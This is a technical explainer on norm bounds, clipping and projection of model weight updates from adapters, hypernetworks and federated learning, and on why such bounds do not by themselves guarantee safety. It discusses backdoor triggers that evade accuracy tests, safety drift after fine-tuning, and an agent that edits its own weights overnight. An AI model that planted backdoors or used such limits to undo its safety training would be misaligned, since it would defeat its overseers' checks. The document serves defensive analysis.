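# Clipping and projecting learned parameter updates: what a norm bound guarantees and what it does not

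## Parameter updates, norms and what a bound is meant to guarantee

A neural network computes its output from its input and its parameters, a long list of numbers set during training. Developers routinely change the parameters afterwards, for example to teach a diagnostic model to recognize another disease or to adapt a language model to a company's documents. Each change alters what the network does and can break something that used to work.

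One family of safeguards limits how much an update can change a model's parameters. Clipping shrinks the update to fit a size limit, while projection replaces the proposed parameters with the nearest ones in a permitted set. Both are short computations with limits fixed in advance, and they appeal mainly because they require no knowledge of where the update came from or what it was for. However, people want these safeguards to prevent the model from doing harm, and a limit on parameters can guarantee that only under further assumptions.

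### Where updates come from

A model's parameters together form a vector θ of p numbers. A parameter update, or weight delta, is a vector u of the same length, and applying it gives a new model with parameters θ′ = θ + u.

The most familiar update is a gradient step. The training program measures the model's error L on some examples, finds the direction in which that error rises fastest, and moves the parameters θ a short way in the opposite direction. The update is u = −η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, takes many such steps, and their sum is the update that matters for safety.

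That sum has as many entries as the model has parameters, 175 billion in the case of the language model GPT-3. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a compact substitute. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) froze each original weight matrix W₀, of size d × k, and trained two thin matrices beside it, B of size d × r and A of size r × k, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. With r = 4, and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the stored file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. The small rank r restricts the form of the change but not how large the change can be, because multiplying B by a thousand makes the change a thousand times larger and leaves its rank the same.

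An update can also come from a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters or an update to them. Ha, Dai and Le (2016) used the term in *HyperNetworks*. The hypernetwork in *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) reads a document once and produces an adapter in under a second, after which the language model answers questions about the document without having it in its context. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a model of 284 billion parameters, and reports that earlier work had stopped at 14 billion. In *vSFT* (2026), a hypernetwork updates an agent's weights repeatedly while the agent works, each time in response to a supervisor's verbal feedback. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (Khan, Ramji and colleagues, 2026) generates a new adapter for every query, or several for the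 same query so that the resulting models can vote on the answer.

In federated learning, updates come from many participants, who train a shared model on data that never leaves their own devices. The server's operator cannot know who all of them are or what they intend. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the scheme for mobile phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, each participant trains it on local data, and the server averages the results, giving more weight to participants with more examples. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a realistic phone deployment at ten million users or more, of whom perhaps 100 to 1,000 take part in a given round.

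### Why limit the update when one could test the model

The obvious alternative is to apply the update and rerun the tests, which sometimes works well. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits its own weights overnight and compares each edited version with the unedited one on practice tasks. Over four nights, it kept one edit and withdrew the others.

There is time to rerun the safety tests when a model is edited once a night, but not when every query gets a new adapter. If the safety test consists of a thousand prompts, running it on each adapter multiplies the computation per answer by roughly a thousand. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) lists further obstacles to full re-validation, including computing costs, delay, and original data that may no longer be accessible. In federated learning, the server may be unable to inspect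 each participant's update, because a protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the combined update.

Several parties want a guarantee that holds before the update exists. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, whose guidelines allow medical device makers to plan future model updates if they can show in advance that the updates are safe. They also consider a company that publishes a language model and wants customers to fine-tune it without undoing its safety training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) examines safety that breaks down after fine-tuning on entirely benign tasks, so the worry extends beyond malicious customers.

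### Measuring an update

Limiting the size of an update requires a way to measure it, and a norm provides one. The choice of norm matters, as the table illustrates with the vector u = (3, −4, 0) and the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (0, −4).

| Norm | What it measures | Value | Updates within a limit ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (Euclidean) | Ordinary length: the root of the sum of squares | 5 for u | A ball of radius ε |
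| L-infinity | The largest single entry, ignoring sign | 4 for u | A box reaching ε either way along each axis |
| L0 | The number of entries that are not zero | 2 for u | Updates that touch at most ε parameters, by any amount |
| Frobenius | The L2 length of a matrix, read as one long vector | 5 for M | A ball in the space of matrix entries |
| Spectral | The greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector | 4 for M | Matrices that stretch no vector by more than ε |

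(Strictly, L0 is no norm, since doubling u leaves the count unchanged. The name has stuck.)

An update can be small by one of these measures and large by another. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the width of GPT-3's layers, and every entry equal to 0.01 stretches the vector of all ones by a factor of about 123, because thousands of small contributions add up in the same direction. For the same reason, a box in many dimensions extends far beyond a Euclidean ball of the same radius. A box that lets each of 175 billion parameters move by up to 0.001 has corners at a Euclidean distance of about 418 from its centre.

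Counting the parts of a network that an edit changes can also give a misleading idea of its effect. The self-upgrading agent's edit changed only one of the network's 1,184 tensors (blocks of weights), by adding a rank-one matrix. But it multiplied the component of the layer's output along one chosen direction by eleven. The agent had picked that direction for its effect on the agent's replies, which became about one token shorter for each unit of strength.

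### The allowed set and its anchor

The allowed set is the set into which updates are forced. The name does not imply that the models inside it are safe. Some systems have an allowed set built in for ordinary engineering reasons. The hypernetwork in *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) squeezes every entry of A and B into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies the product by fixed constants, one of them 0.01, to control the magnitude of its updates. With the paper's settings, the allowed set is a box in which no weight can move by more than 0.08. One variant of Khan and colleagues' method permits only weighted averages of a bank of reference adapters. That set is also bounded, though its purpose is to keep the samples near useful adapters.

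The anchor is the parameter vector from which the size of an update is measured, and it sits at the centre of the ball or box. If the anchor is the original model, a limit of 1 keeps every later version within a distance of 1 from it. The limit is much weaker if the anchor is reset to the current model at each update, because a hundred updates in the same direction can move the model a distance of 100. Sun and colleagues measure from the current model in each round, which is natural in federated learning, where the shared model is meant to move away from its starting point.

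A third kind of allowed set, after the ball and the box, is a subspace, which restricts the direction of an update. It contains all the updates that can be built from certain directions, chosen in the hope that they don't affect safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to layers that turn an input x into Wx, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Its method uses the original model to compute, once, a projection matrix Π that maps inputs arising from harmful prompts nearly to zero. It then replaces each update ΔW with ΔWΠ, so the layer's output on those prompts stays almost the same. A subspace doesn't limit the size of an update, so a bounded set requires an added size limit.

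Some evidence supports this attention to direction. *AsFT* (2025) compared directions in the parameters of Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. The model stayed safe over a substantial range along the line from the unaligned to the aligned version, while harmful fine-tuning pushed mostly at right angles to that line. A norm ball limits movement equally in both directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, however, contends that keeping updates at right angles to the safety-critical directions "offers false reassurance", because the first steps may avoid those directions but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards them. Projection at every step keeps the update inside the chosen subspace, but a subspace computed from the original model may no longer be the right one after the model has moved.

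### What the model must pass

"Harm" is too vague to compute, so a specification replaces it with a precise test that a model must pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues base the test on a score φ(θ, x, y) for a model with parameters θ on an input x with correct answer y. Lower scores are better, and the average of φ over the inputs the model is meant for must not exceed a threshold δ. In their experiments this average is one minus accuracy, so with δ = 0.1 the model must answer at least 90 per cent of inputs correctly.

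They call an update mechanism δ-safe if the updated model meets this threshold whatever data the mechanism receives. The starting model must therefore meet it too, since the new data might be empty. A mechanism that never changes the model is then δ-safe, so the definition does not require updates to be useful. Usefulness has to come from making the allowed set as large as the test permits.

### From a small update to an absence of harm

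The case for clipping or projection rests on two inferences that do not hold as they stand: that a bounded update gives bounded behaviour, and that bounded behaviour rules out the harm in question.

To use the size of an update to limit how much a model's behaviour changes, we also need a limit on the model's sensitivity. This is a constant K such that, for every allowed update and every relevant input, the output changes by at most K times the size of the update. For a single layer this is exact, because the change in Wx is never longer than the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. With layers in series, the effect of updating one layer also depends on the weights of the others. For example, a toy network might multiply its input x first by a = 1 and then by b = 100. Raising a by 0.01 changes the output from 100x to 101x, while raising b by 0.01 changes it only to 100.01x, so two updates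 with equal norms differ in effect by a factor of 100.

A large parameter change can also leave the function unchanged. Suppose a network's units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten moves the parameters very far but gives exactly the same function. A norm bound would rule out this harmless update while allowing the change to a.

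A bound on the change in a model's behaviour protects against harm only if three further conditions hold. First, the anchor must be sound, since staying close to a bad model preserves its faults. Second, the allowed change must be smaller than the change that would do damage, which can be small. For example, if a model picks the more likely of two answers and their probabilities are 51 and 49 per cent, a shift of just over one percentage point reverses its decision. Third, the measurement of behaviour must cover the inputs on which the harm would occur.

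Backdoors are designed to defeat that last condition. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who has a network trained elsewhere and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches a target. They built a traffic-sign classifier that read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a particular sticker was present. It would have passed the customer's test because it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. When they retrained a backdoored classifier of U.S. signs to read Swedish ones, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25 per cent on average, so a customer who used the tampered network as an anchor would have inherited the fault. Average scores are poor at detecting backdoors. If the trigger appears in one input out of 10,000, a model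 that fails on every such input adds at most 0.0001 to its average error.

Discussions of safe updating tend to conflate three claims: the update is small, the outputs change little, and the model passes the stated test. None of these implies another without a further premise. A model that only just meets its threshold can fail after a slight change in its outputs, and a model can pass while answering quite differently on everything the test leaves out. Often the update is meant to change the model's answers. Devine and colleagues' adapters, for example, raise the share of correctly predicted next tokens in unseen documents from 63.4 to 84.9 per cent, which they could not do without changing the outputs.

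A certified region is an allowed set in which every parameter vector provably passes the specification. It connects the first claim to the third without a separate estimate of how far the outputs move. The proof covers only the specification. If the specification is average accuracy on ordinary traffic signs, a model can be well inside the region and still misread every stop sign with a sticker on it.

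## Carrying out the clipping or projection

Forcing an update to respect a chosen limit takes a few lines of code. There are several ways to do this, and they turn the same proposed update into different models. Some also let a model end up far outside the limit even though every operation worked correctly.

### Rescaling and clamping

Rescaling multiplies the whole update by one number. For a limit c on the L2 norm, the rule is

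clip(u) = u · min(1, c / ‖u‖₂).

Rescaling shortens an update that exceeds the length limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An update already shorter than the limit is unchanged. Clamping treats each entry separately, replacing anything above c with c and anything below −c with −c. With c = 1, (3, 4) becomes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. This is longer than the rescaled update and points in a different direction, because it changes both parameters equally.

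Each operation is a projection onto its own set. The nearest point to the proposed update (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8) in the disc of radius 1 and (1, 1) in the square of half-width 1. Dividing the update by 4 also brings it into the square. The result, (0.75, 1), keeps the direction but is slightly further from (3, 4), at a distance of 3.75 instead of 3.61.

Preserving an update's direction can be a disadvantage when one entry is faulty. Suppose an update has a thousand entries of 0.1 and one faulty entry of 100. Rescaling it to fit in a box of half-width 1 divides every entry by 100, which shrinks the thousand ordinary entries to 0.001. Clamping reduces the faulty entry to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

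### Clipping a matrix

Singular-value clipping is another option for a weight matrix. Any matrix M factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect vectors and Σ stretches them along separate axes by factors called singular values. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. Clipping replaces each singular value above c with c and puts the matrix back together. With a limit of 1 and singular values of 5 and 0.5, the options compare as follows.

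| Operation | Singular values afterwards | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5.02 |
| Clip the singular values at 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Rescale to Frobenius norm 1 | 0.995 and 0.0995 | 0.995 | 1 |

Both methods shrink the strong component to almost the same size. Singular-value clipping leaves the weak component unchanged, whereas rescaling cuts it to a fifth. Clipping therefore keeps more of the update, but it also changes the ratio of the strong component to the weak one from 10:1 to 2:1, so the clipped update differs from the proposed one in direction as well as size. If the weak component was the harmful one, it now makes up a larger share of the update.

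### One limit for the model or one for each layer

A model has many weight matrices, and the limit can apply to all of them together or to each separately. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) argues for a single global limit in a related problem. Its method trains the model to perform well even when its weights shift slightly, using a second set of adapters to perturb them during training. With a separate limit for each layer, the total perturbation grows with the number of layers. If 32 layers each reach a norm of 1, their combined norm is 5.7. In the paper's ablation, global clipping gave better final performance and more stable training than per-layer clipping or none. However, the comparison used the same numerical limit for global and per-layer clipping, which allowed the per-layer version a larger total, and the method was meant to improve accuracy.

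Safety gives a reason to prefer separate limits. A global limit lets an update spend its whole allowance in the most sensitive layer, and in the toy network described earlier, the same change had a hundred times more effect in one place than in the other. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) derives an inequality of this kind for attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs parts of its input against each other. When the prompt changes, the shift in attention is at most a term for the prompt plus

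Γ · (‖ΔW_Q‖ + ‖ΔW_K‖),

where the norms are Frobenius norms, ΔW_Q and ΔW_K are the updates to the two matrices that determine the attention scores, and Γ differs from layer to layer. Equal limits therefore permit unequal shifts. The paper adds the size of the updates to the training loss as a penalty, which discourages large updates without ruling them out.

A program can enforce both a per-layer limit and a limit on the whole update by clipping each layer first and then rescaling the update. Rescaling can only shrink the layers, so the result satisfies both limits.

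### Limiting each step or the whole journey

A limit on each training step still lets the steps add up, as does an anchor that resets at every update. A thousand steps clipped at 0.01 can move a model a distance of 10 if they all point the same way. Steps in random directions would typically move it only about 0.3, so a developer who watches ordinary training runs may never see the drift that the limit allows.

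Projection around a fixed anchor θ₀ caps the total. After each step the program replaces the parameters θ with

θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) · min(1, R / ‖θ − θ₀‖₂).

With R = 1, the first hundred of the thousand aligned steps take the model to the edge of the ball. The remaining nine hundred can move it along the edge but no further out.

In a training recipe, "clipping" usually means gradient clipping, which is weaker than clipping or projecting the parameter update itself. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026), for example, clips gradients at norm 1.0 while training a network that combines adapters. The optimizer, AdamW, then divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's recent size, so shrinking every gradient by a factor of ten would hardly change the steps. This sort of clipping protects training against sudden spikes in the gradient, but it doesn't bound how far the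 parameters move.

If only the final model needs to be inside the ball, one could train freely and project once at the end. This gives the same guarantee on the final parameters, but the model may be much worse. For example, suppose the error is 100(x − 1)² + (y − 3)² and the ball has radius 1 around zero. Free training arrives at (1, 3), where the error is zero, and projection then moves the model to (0.32, 0.95), where the error is 51. Projecting after every small step applies the constraint during training and leads to about (0.93, 0.36), where the error is 7.4. Only projection at every step also keeps the intermediate versions inside the ball, which matters if the model is already in use while it learns.

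A robotics experiment shows what happens when the limit applies to each change and nothing limits the total. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, built small controllers whose weights keep changing while a simulated robot moves. Each connection changes according to the activity x and y of the two neurons it joins, by

Δw = η(a·xy + b·x + c·y + d),

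and an evolutionary search chooses the coefficients. Without a limit, the weights grew indefinitely. On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, Dittrich and colleagues tried clamping each change to between −ε and ε, with seven thresholds from 1 to 10,000. The best was 5. Tight clipping limited the learning signal, and loose clipping permitted divergence.

Every clipped version did worse than max normalization, which divides all the weights in a layer by the largest absolute weight after each update. This keeps every weight between −1 and 1, and it raised the average score on the task from 3,370 with no limit to 6,385. The clamp was at a disadvantage because it limited the size of each update rather than the weights themselves. These controllers can update 20 times a second, so with a threshold of 5 a weight can still change by 100 in one second.

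Max normalization differs from anchored projection because it enlarges small weights as well as shrinking large ones, turning (0.2, −0.1) into (1, −0.5), and ignores the controller's starting weights. Bounding the weights also didn't make the controller robust. In one version, the weights oscillated in time with the robot's gait, and when the experimenters paused the updates, the robot could no longer move. An operator who froze the weights in response to a problem would therefore have caused a failure. A version that updated less often and averaged the neurons' activity over time settled on nearly constant weights, and pausing its updates had little effect.

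### Adapters and their sums

A low-rank adapter changes a layer's weights by αBA, where α is a scale factor, so the limit has to apply to this product. Limiting A and B separately is a poor substitute. Multiplying B by ten and dividing A by ten leaves the product unchanged, so a factor can exceed its limit even when the update is small. The product can also be large when the entries of both factors are small. For example, if all entries of A and B lie between −1 and 1 and the rank is 8, an entry of BA can reach 8.

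Measuring the product BA takes little computation because there is no need to form the full matrix. The squared Frobenius norm of BA equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (BᵀB)(AAᵀ), where BᵀB and AAᵀ are both r × r. To get the singular values, a program can factor B as Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ as Q₂R₂, where Q₁ and Q₂ each have perpendicular columns of length one. The nonzero singular values of BA are those of the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ.

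Rescaling and singular-value clipping both keep the rank at r or below, so the result still fits the adapter's format. Clamping the entries of the product generally does not keep the rank that low. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has rank one, but clamping its entries at 2 gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 1), which has rank two and cannot be stored in a rank-one adapter.

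Even if each adapter's norm is correctly limited, the combined update can exceed that limit when a system loads several adapters at once. Two adapters of norm 1 that push in the same direction add up to an update of norm 2. The hypernetwork of Charakorn and colleagues routinely combines adapters. It divides a long document into chunks, generates an adapter for each, and stacks the factors side by side, which is equivalent to adding their products. In one test it handled 40 chunks with almost no loss of accuracy, and a limit of 1 on each chunk's adapter would have allowed a total norm of up to 40.

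The sum comes closer to that maximum when its members are better aligned. For N adapters of equal norm c whose average pairwise cosine similarity is s (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles), the norm of the sum is c√(N + N(N − 1)s). Yang and colleagues measured the norms and cosine similarities of Charakorn and colleagues' adapters and of those from a second document-reading hypernetwork, which *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced. For comparison, they also measured adapters they had fine-tuned directly on the same passages. The last column applies the formula to their averages.

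| Origin of the adapters | Base model | Average Frobenius norm | Average cosine | Norm of a sum of ten, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charakorn and colleagues | Gemma2-2B | 30.2 | 0.144 | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | Gemma2-2B | 5.6 | 0.005 | 3.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 209.4 | 0.888 | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the passages | Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 0.001 | 3.2 |

A rule of thumb from fine-tuning is that the sum of ten adapters has about three times the norm of one. This rule would badly underestimate the norm of the sum in Liu and colleagues' system.

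Yang and colleagues also tested how such sums affect a model's answers, scoring their overlap with the correct ones from 0 to 100. With the adapter for the right document, Charakorn and colleagues' system scored 66.8 and Liu and colleagues' scored 56.8. Summing two documents' adapters lowered the scores to 30.9 and 12.2, and summing ten lowered them to 0.6 and 0.0. Rescaling each sum to the average norm of its members raised the ten-document scores to 20.0 and 21.7. Excess size therefore explains the complete collapse, but most of the loss remains after correcting it, because ten documents now share a norm that used to be available to one.

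Large sums don't always break a model, as the 40-chunk test shows, though that system only had to retrieve a four-digit number from filler text and had been trained on stacks of up to eight chunks. An operator who wants a guarantee still has to limit the sum of everything loaded at once. If that limit is c, limiting each of N adapters to c/N is enough, whatever their directions. Alternatively, the program can add the adapters first and rescale the total. For an agent like the one in *vSFT*, whose hypernetwork repeatedly changes its weights in response to feedback, the limit has to apply after every update to the total change from the original model.

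### When the update depends on what the generator reads

A fine-tuned adapter is fixed, so it can be measured once. The same is true of the adapter in *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gębala, 2026), which a hypernetwork generates using only learned vectors as inputs, one set for each layer. Those vectors stop changing after training, so the hypernetwork always produces the same adapter.

A hypernetwork H that reads documents produces a new update H(x) for each document x. The limit ‖H(x)‖ ≤ c must therefore hold for every possible x, including a document written to provoke a large update. Measuring the norms of a thousand updates does not guarantee that the next one will be within the limit.

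The size of an update can also vary greatly by design. *UnHype* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that makes image generators forget chosen concepts. Given a safe concept, the hypernetwork produces an update close to zero, so the image generator behaves as before. A tester who tried only safe inputs would conclude that all the updates were tiny.

A harmless text can also produce a harmful update. Charakorn and colleagues gave their hypernetwork the sentence "You are a useful assistant." and tested the adapted model on reading-comprehension questions about something else. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 for the unadapted model with the same sentence in its prompt. A chapter from an unrelated book had a similar but smaller effect. They suspect that the hypernetwork had learned to prepare the model for questions about the input text, since its training data contained no others, and they suggest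 adding unrelated questions to that data. A norm limit might reduce the interference by weakening the adapter, but it wouldn't correct what the hypernetwork had learned.

In practice, training is the main limit on the size of such updates. In Charakorn and colleagues' system, the change to a layer is αBA with a separate, learned α for each layer, and the equation includes no maximum. Liu and colleagues cut the output of their hypernetwork's last layer into pieces and reshape them directly into A and B, without clipping. The clearest exception is the hypernetwork mentioned earlier that squeezes every adapter entry into a fixed range.

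Some architectures may contain a norm limit that nobody added for safety. Yang and colleagues mention a normalization step in Charakorn and colleagues' hypernetwork, before the part that produces the adapter. If that step gives every internal vector a fixed length and the remaining part is a single matrix, the output's norm can't exceed the fixed length times the matrix's spectral norm for any document. Someone with access to the weights could calculate this maximum, but it might be far too large to be useful.

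Another route is to limit how fast the output changes with the input. Sapkota and San (2026), in *hyperFastRL*, use a hypernetwork to generate complete controllers for a simulated chaotic flow. Its only input is a number μ between −0.225 and 0.225 that describes the forcing on the flow. They apply spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by their spectral norm, to every linear layer of the hypernetwork to control its sensitivity and stabilize training. If the hypernetwork's overall sensitivity is at most K, the generated weights stay within 0.225K of those generated for μ = 0. Normalizing the layers is not enough to determine K, because the hypernetwork also contains shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, and each can double the sensitivity. The approach suits a single number much better than text, because documents have no comparably short range.

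Sapkota and San bound the controller's actions separately, with an output function that keeps each action between −1 and 1 for any generated weights. This limits behaviour directly, without an argument about parameters, but a series of permitted actions can still do damage.

The dependable solution for document-reading hypernetworks is to put the clipping operation between the generator and the model, so that every update passes through it. The limit then holds for all contexts without any analysis of the generator. The operation must come after any scale factor. *LatentSkill* (2026) studies scaling a generated adapter to control an agent's behaviour, and an adapter within its limit may exceed it after a user doubles the scale. A global limit can be applied only after all the layers' updates have been generated. The generator in *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) produces them together, but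 Charakorn and colleagues' memory-saving mode produces them one layer at a time, so a program using that mode would have to collect all the norms before applying any update.

The choice of anchor also matters because generated adapters are typically large. A Frobenius limit of 10 would leave a fine-tuned adapter of average size on Qwen3-8B unchanged, but would shrink Liu and colleagues' average-sized adapter by a factor of 21. However, a single direction common to all documents accounts for 88.8 per cent of the generated adapters' combined squared length, so moving the anchor to the original model plus the average adapter would reduce the typical distance from 209 to about 70. The new anchor would also have to pass the specification, even though nobody meant to use it as a model on its own.

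### Squashing functions and training with the limit in place

A hard operation such as clamping can keep a generator's output within a limit, and so can a smooth squashing function, which maps every number into a fixed range. Two common squashing functions are tanh and softsign, v/(1 + |v|). The table gives their outputs for a limit of 1, with the slope in brackets. The slope is the fraction of a training signal that passes back through the function to the generator.

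| Raw output | Clamp | tanh | Softsign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (1) | 0.46 (0.79) | 0.33 (0.44) |
| 3 | 1 (0) | 0.995 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.06) |
| 10 | 1 (0) | 1.00 (0.00000001) | 0.91 (0.008) |

All three hold for any context. Clamping leaves permitted values unchanged but gives the generator no signal about entries beyond the limit, so an entry at 10 gets no correction even if it should be negative. Squashing retains some signal but shrinks values that were already acceptable. Sapkota and San chose softsign over tanh for their controller's actions to eliminate vanishing slopes, but the table suggests that softsign only reduces the problem.

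Rescaling to an L2 limit behaves differently from both. It blocks the part of the signal that would lengthen or shorten the raw output and passes the part that would turn it, so the generator can still learn a better direction. The part that passes is reduced by the factor c/‖v‖, which is one fifth for the vector (3, 4) and a limit of 1. Raw outputs may grow longer during training, because a step at right angles to a vector lengthens it, and longer raw outputs weaken the signal further. A small penalty on the excess length counteracts this.

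These slopes matter only if the limit is in place during training. *Parametric Skills* trains a hypernetwork that turns written descriptions of skills into adapters, keeping the language model frozen while the training signal passes back through the generated adapters. Projecting the adapters at that point would be natural, and the hypernetwork would then learn to produce adapters that work well within the limit, as in the earlier example of projecting after every step. If the developer adds the projection only at deployment, users get a model whose adapter was never evaluated in training and is perhaps 21 times weaker than the one that was.

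Training with the limit improves usefulness, but the guarantee comes from the operation at deployment. A generator that has always produced small updates under a penalty can still produce a large one for an unfamiliar document. (Some hypernetworks output an interval for each weight instead of a single number, which makes a guarantee over the whole range possible.)

### Rounding after projection

Developers often store a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit format has only 16 values, and if they are 0.02 apart, rounding can move a weight by up to 0.01. Rounding after a projection into a box of half-width 0.004 can therefore move a weight back outside the box.

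Suppose an anchor weight is 0.108, so the box runs from 0.104 to 0.112. Projection puts the updated weight at 0.112, and rounding then moves it to 0.12, three times as far from the anchor as the limit allows. Rounding down to 0.10 would also put the weight outside the box. The box is 0.008 wide and the storable values are 0.02 apart, so about 60 per cent of such boxes contain no storable value.

Making the rounded model the anchor solves that problem, but rounding can then erase the update. If the anchor weight is 0.10, the box runs from 0.096 to 0.104, and every value in it rounds back to 0.10, so the weight stays inside the limit only because it hasn't changed.

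Under an L2 limit, rounding errors accumulate across the weights. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, rounding a million weights moves the model an L2 distance of about 5.8, far more than a limit of 1 allows. Many 4-bit formats also set the spacing for each block of weights from the largest weight in the block, so updating one weight can change the stored values of the others in that block.

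A developer can avoid most of this by keeping the adapter in a more precise format beside the 4-bit model and adding its contribution as the model runs. The rounded model is then the right anchor. More precise formats also round weights, but by less. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so storing a weight there can move it by up to 0.0039, nearly the half-width of the box. For the final check, a program should therefore load the file that users will run, convert its contents back to ordinary numbers, include every active adapter at its final scale, and measure the distance from the anchor again.

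## Choosing the size of the bound: how far behaviour can move inside it

Clipping and projection enforce whatever limit the developer sets. To choose a sensible limit, the developer needs to know how much the model's behaviour can change within it. The developer can calculate this exactly for a model with two weights, but for a language model the known formulas usually overestimate the change by too much to be useful.

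### The exact radius for a linear model

Suppose a model with weights w = (1, 0.1) refuses a request with features x when the score w·x is positive, and complies otherwise. A harmful request with features x = (0.1, 1) scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the model refuses it.

An update u changes the score by u·x. If the score starts at 0.2, an update of length 0.25 pointing directly against x lowers it by 0.251, which is enough to make the model comply. An update of length 10 at right angles to x doesn't change the score. A limit of 1 on the L2 norm would therefore clip the second update, which is harmless, and leave the harmful one unchanged.

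To find the safe radius, consider the worst update of each length. Among all updates of length r, the one pointing against x lowers the score most, by r‖x‖₂. The model keeps refusing as long as this is less than 0.2, so the radius is

w·x / ‖x‖₂ = 0.2 / 1.005 ≈ 0.199.

In a box of half-width c, the worst update moves each weight by c in the direction that lowers the score. The total drop is c(|x₁| + |x₂|) = 1.1c, which reaches 0.2 at a half-width of 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.182. Every update strictly inside the ball or the box at its limit preserves the refusal. Many updates outside both also preserve it, because an update u is safe whenever u·x > −0.2, and the ball and the box are only the largest ones around the anchor that fit in that half-plane.

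These numbers hold for one request. A second harmful request, (0, 1), has a score of 0.1, and the update of length 10 that left the first request refused can lower this score to −0.895. Protecting both requests reduces the L2 radius to 0.1, and adding a request that the model only just refuses would reduce it almost to zero. But some large updates change no decisions. For example, adding 9w to the weights, an update of length 9.05, multiplies every score by ten.

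### From one layer to many

In a network with several layers, the effect of an update depends on the layers after it. The usual measure of their sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant. A function f has a Lipschitz bound K if ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all pairs of inputs, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. Under the L2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a single weight matrix is its spectral norm.

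The definition concerns changes to the input, but it also matters for changes to the weights, because an update to the first layer changes the input to the later layers. Their Lipschitz constant limits how much they can amplify that change. This is why changing the first weight affected the output so much more than changing the second in the toy network with weights 1 and 100.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a bound for a whole network. Let Wᵢ be the weight matrix of layer i, Uᵢ the update to it, and B the greatest length an input can have. Then the output changes by at most

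e · B · (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_d‖) · (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖),

where e ≈ 2.718 and all the matrix norms are spectral. The bound applies to feed-forward networks with d layers and no bias terms, whose units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. It also requires each Uᵢ to have at most 1/d of the spectral norm of its layer.

The proof bounds the discrepancy between the original and updated networks layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the discrepancy it receives by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Uᵢ‖, then adds a new discrepancy of at most ‖Uᵢ‖ times the length of that layer's input in the original network. Because the norm of each update is at most 1/d of its layer's norm, the extra growth over d layers is at most a factor of (1 + 1/d)^d, which never exceeds e.

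The table works this out for ten layers, inputs of length at most 1 and a layer update of spectral norm 0.01.

| Spectral norm of every layer | Bound on the output change | Actual change in a chain of single units | Layer update the bound permits for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.026 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 | 4.0 | 0.00068 |
| 2 | 139 | 52 | 0.00005 |

The same limit on the update gives very different guarantees for different base models. The steep growth can occur in an actual network, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. In a network with one unit per layer and an input of 1, the output is the product of the weights. If there are ten weights, all equal to 2, raising each to 2.01 increases the output by about 52.

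The size of each update appears in the formula only as a fraction of its layer's norm, so a developer could cap each update at a fixed percentage of its layer's spectral norm. In the toy network, this would treat the two weights alike, because raising either by 1 per cent changes the output by 1 per cent.

Whether an output change of 139 matters depends on the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the runner-up. If the vector of scores moves by a distance Δ, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most √2·Δ. The last column of the table gives the largest update per layer that, by this bound, cannot reverse a decision with a margin of 1.

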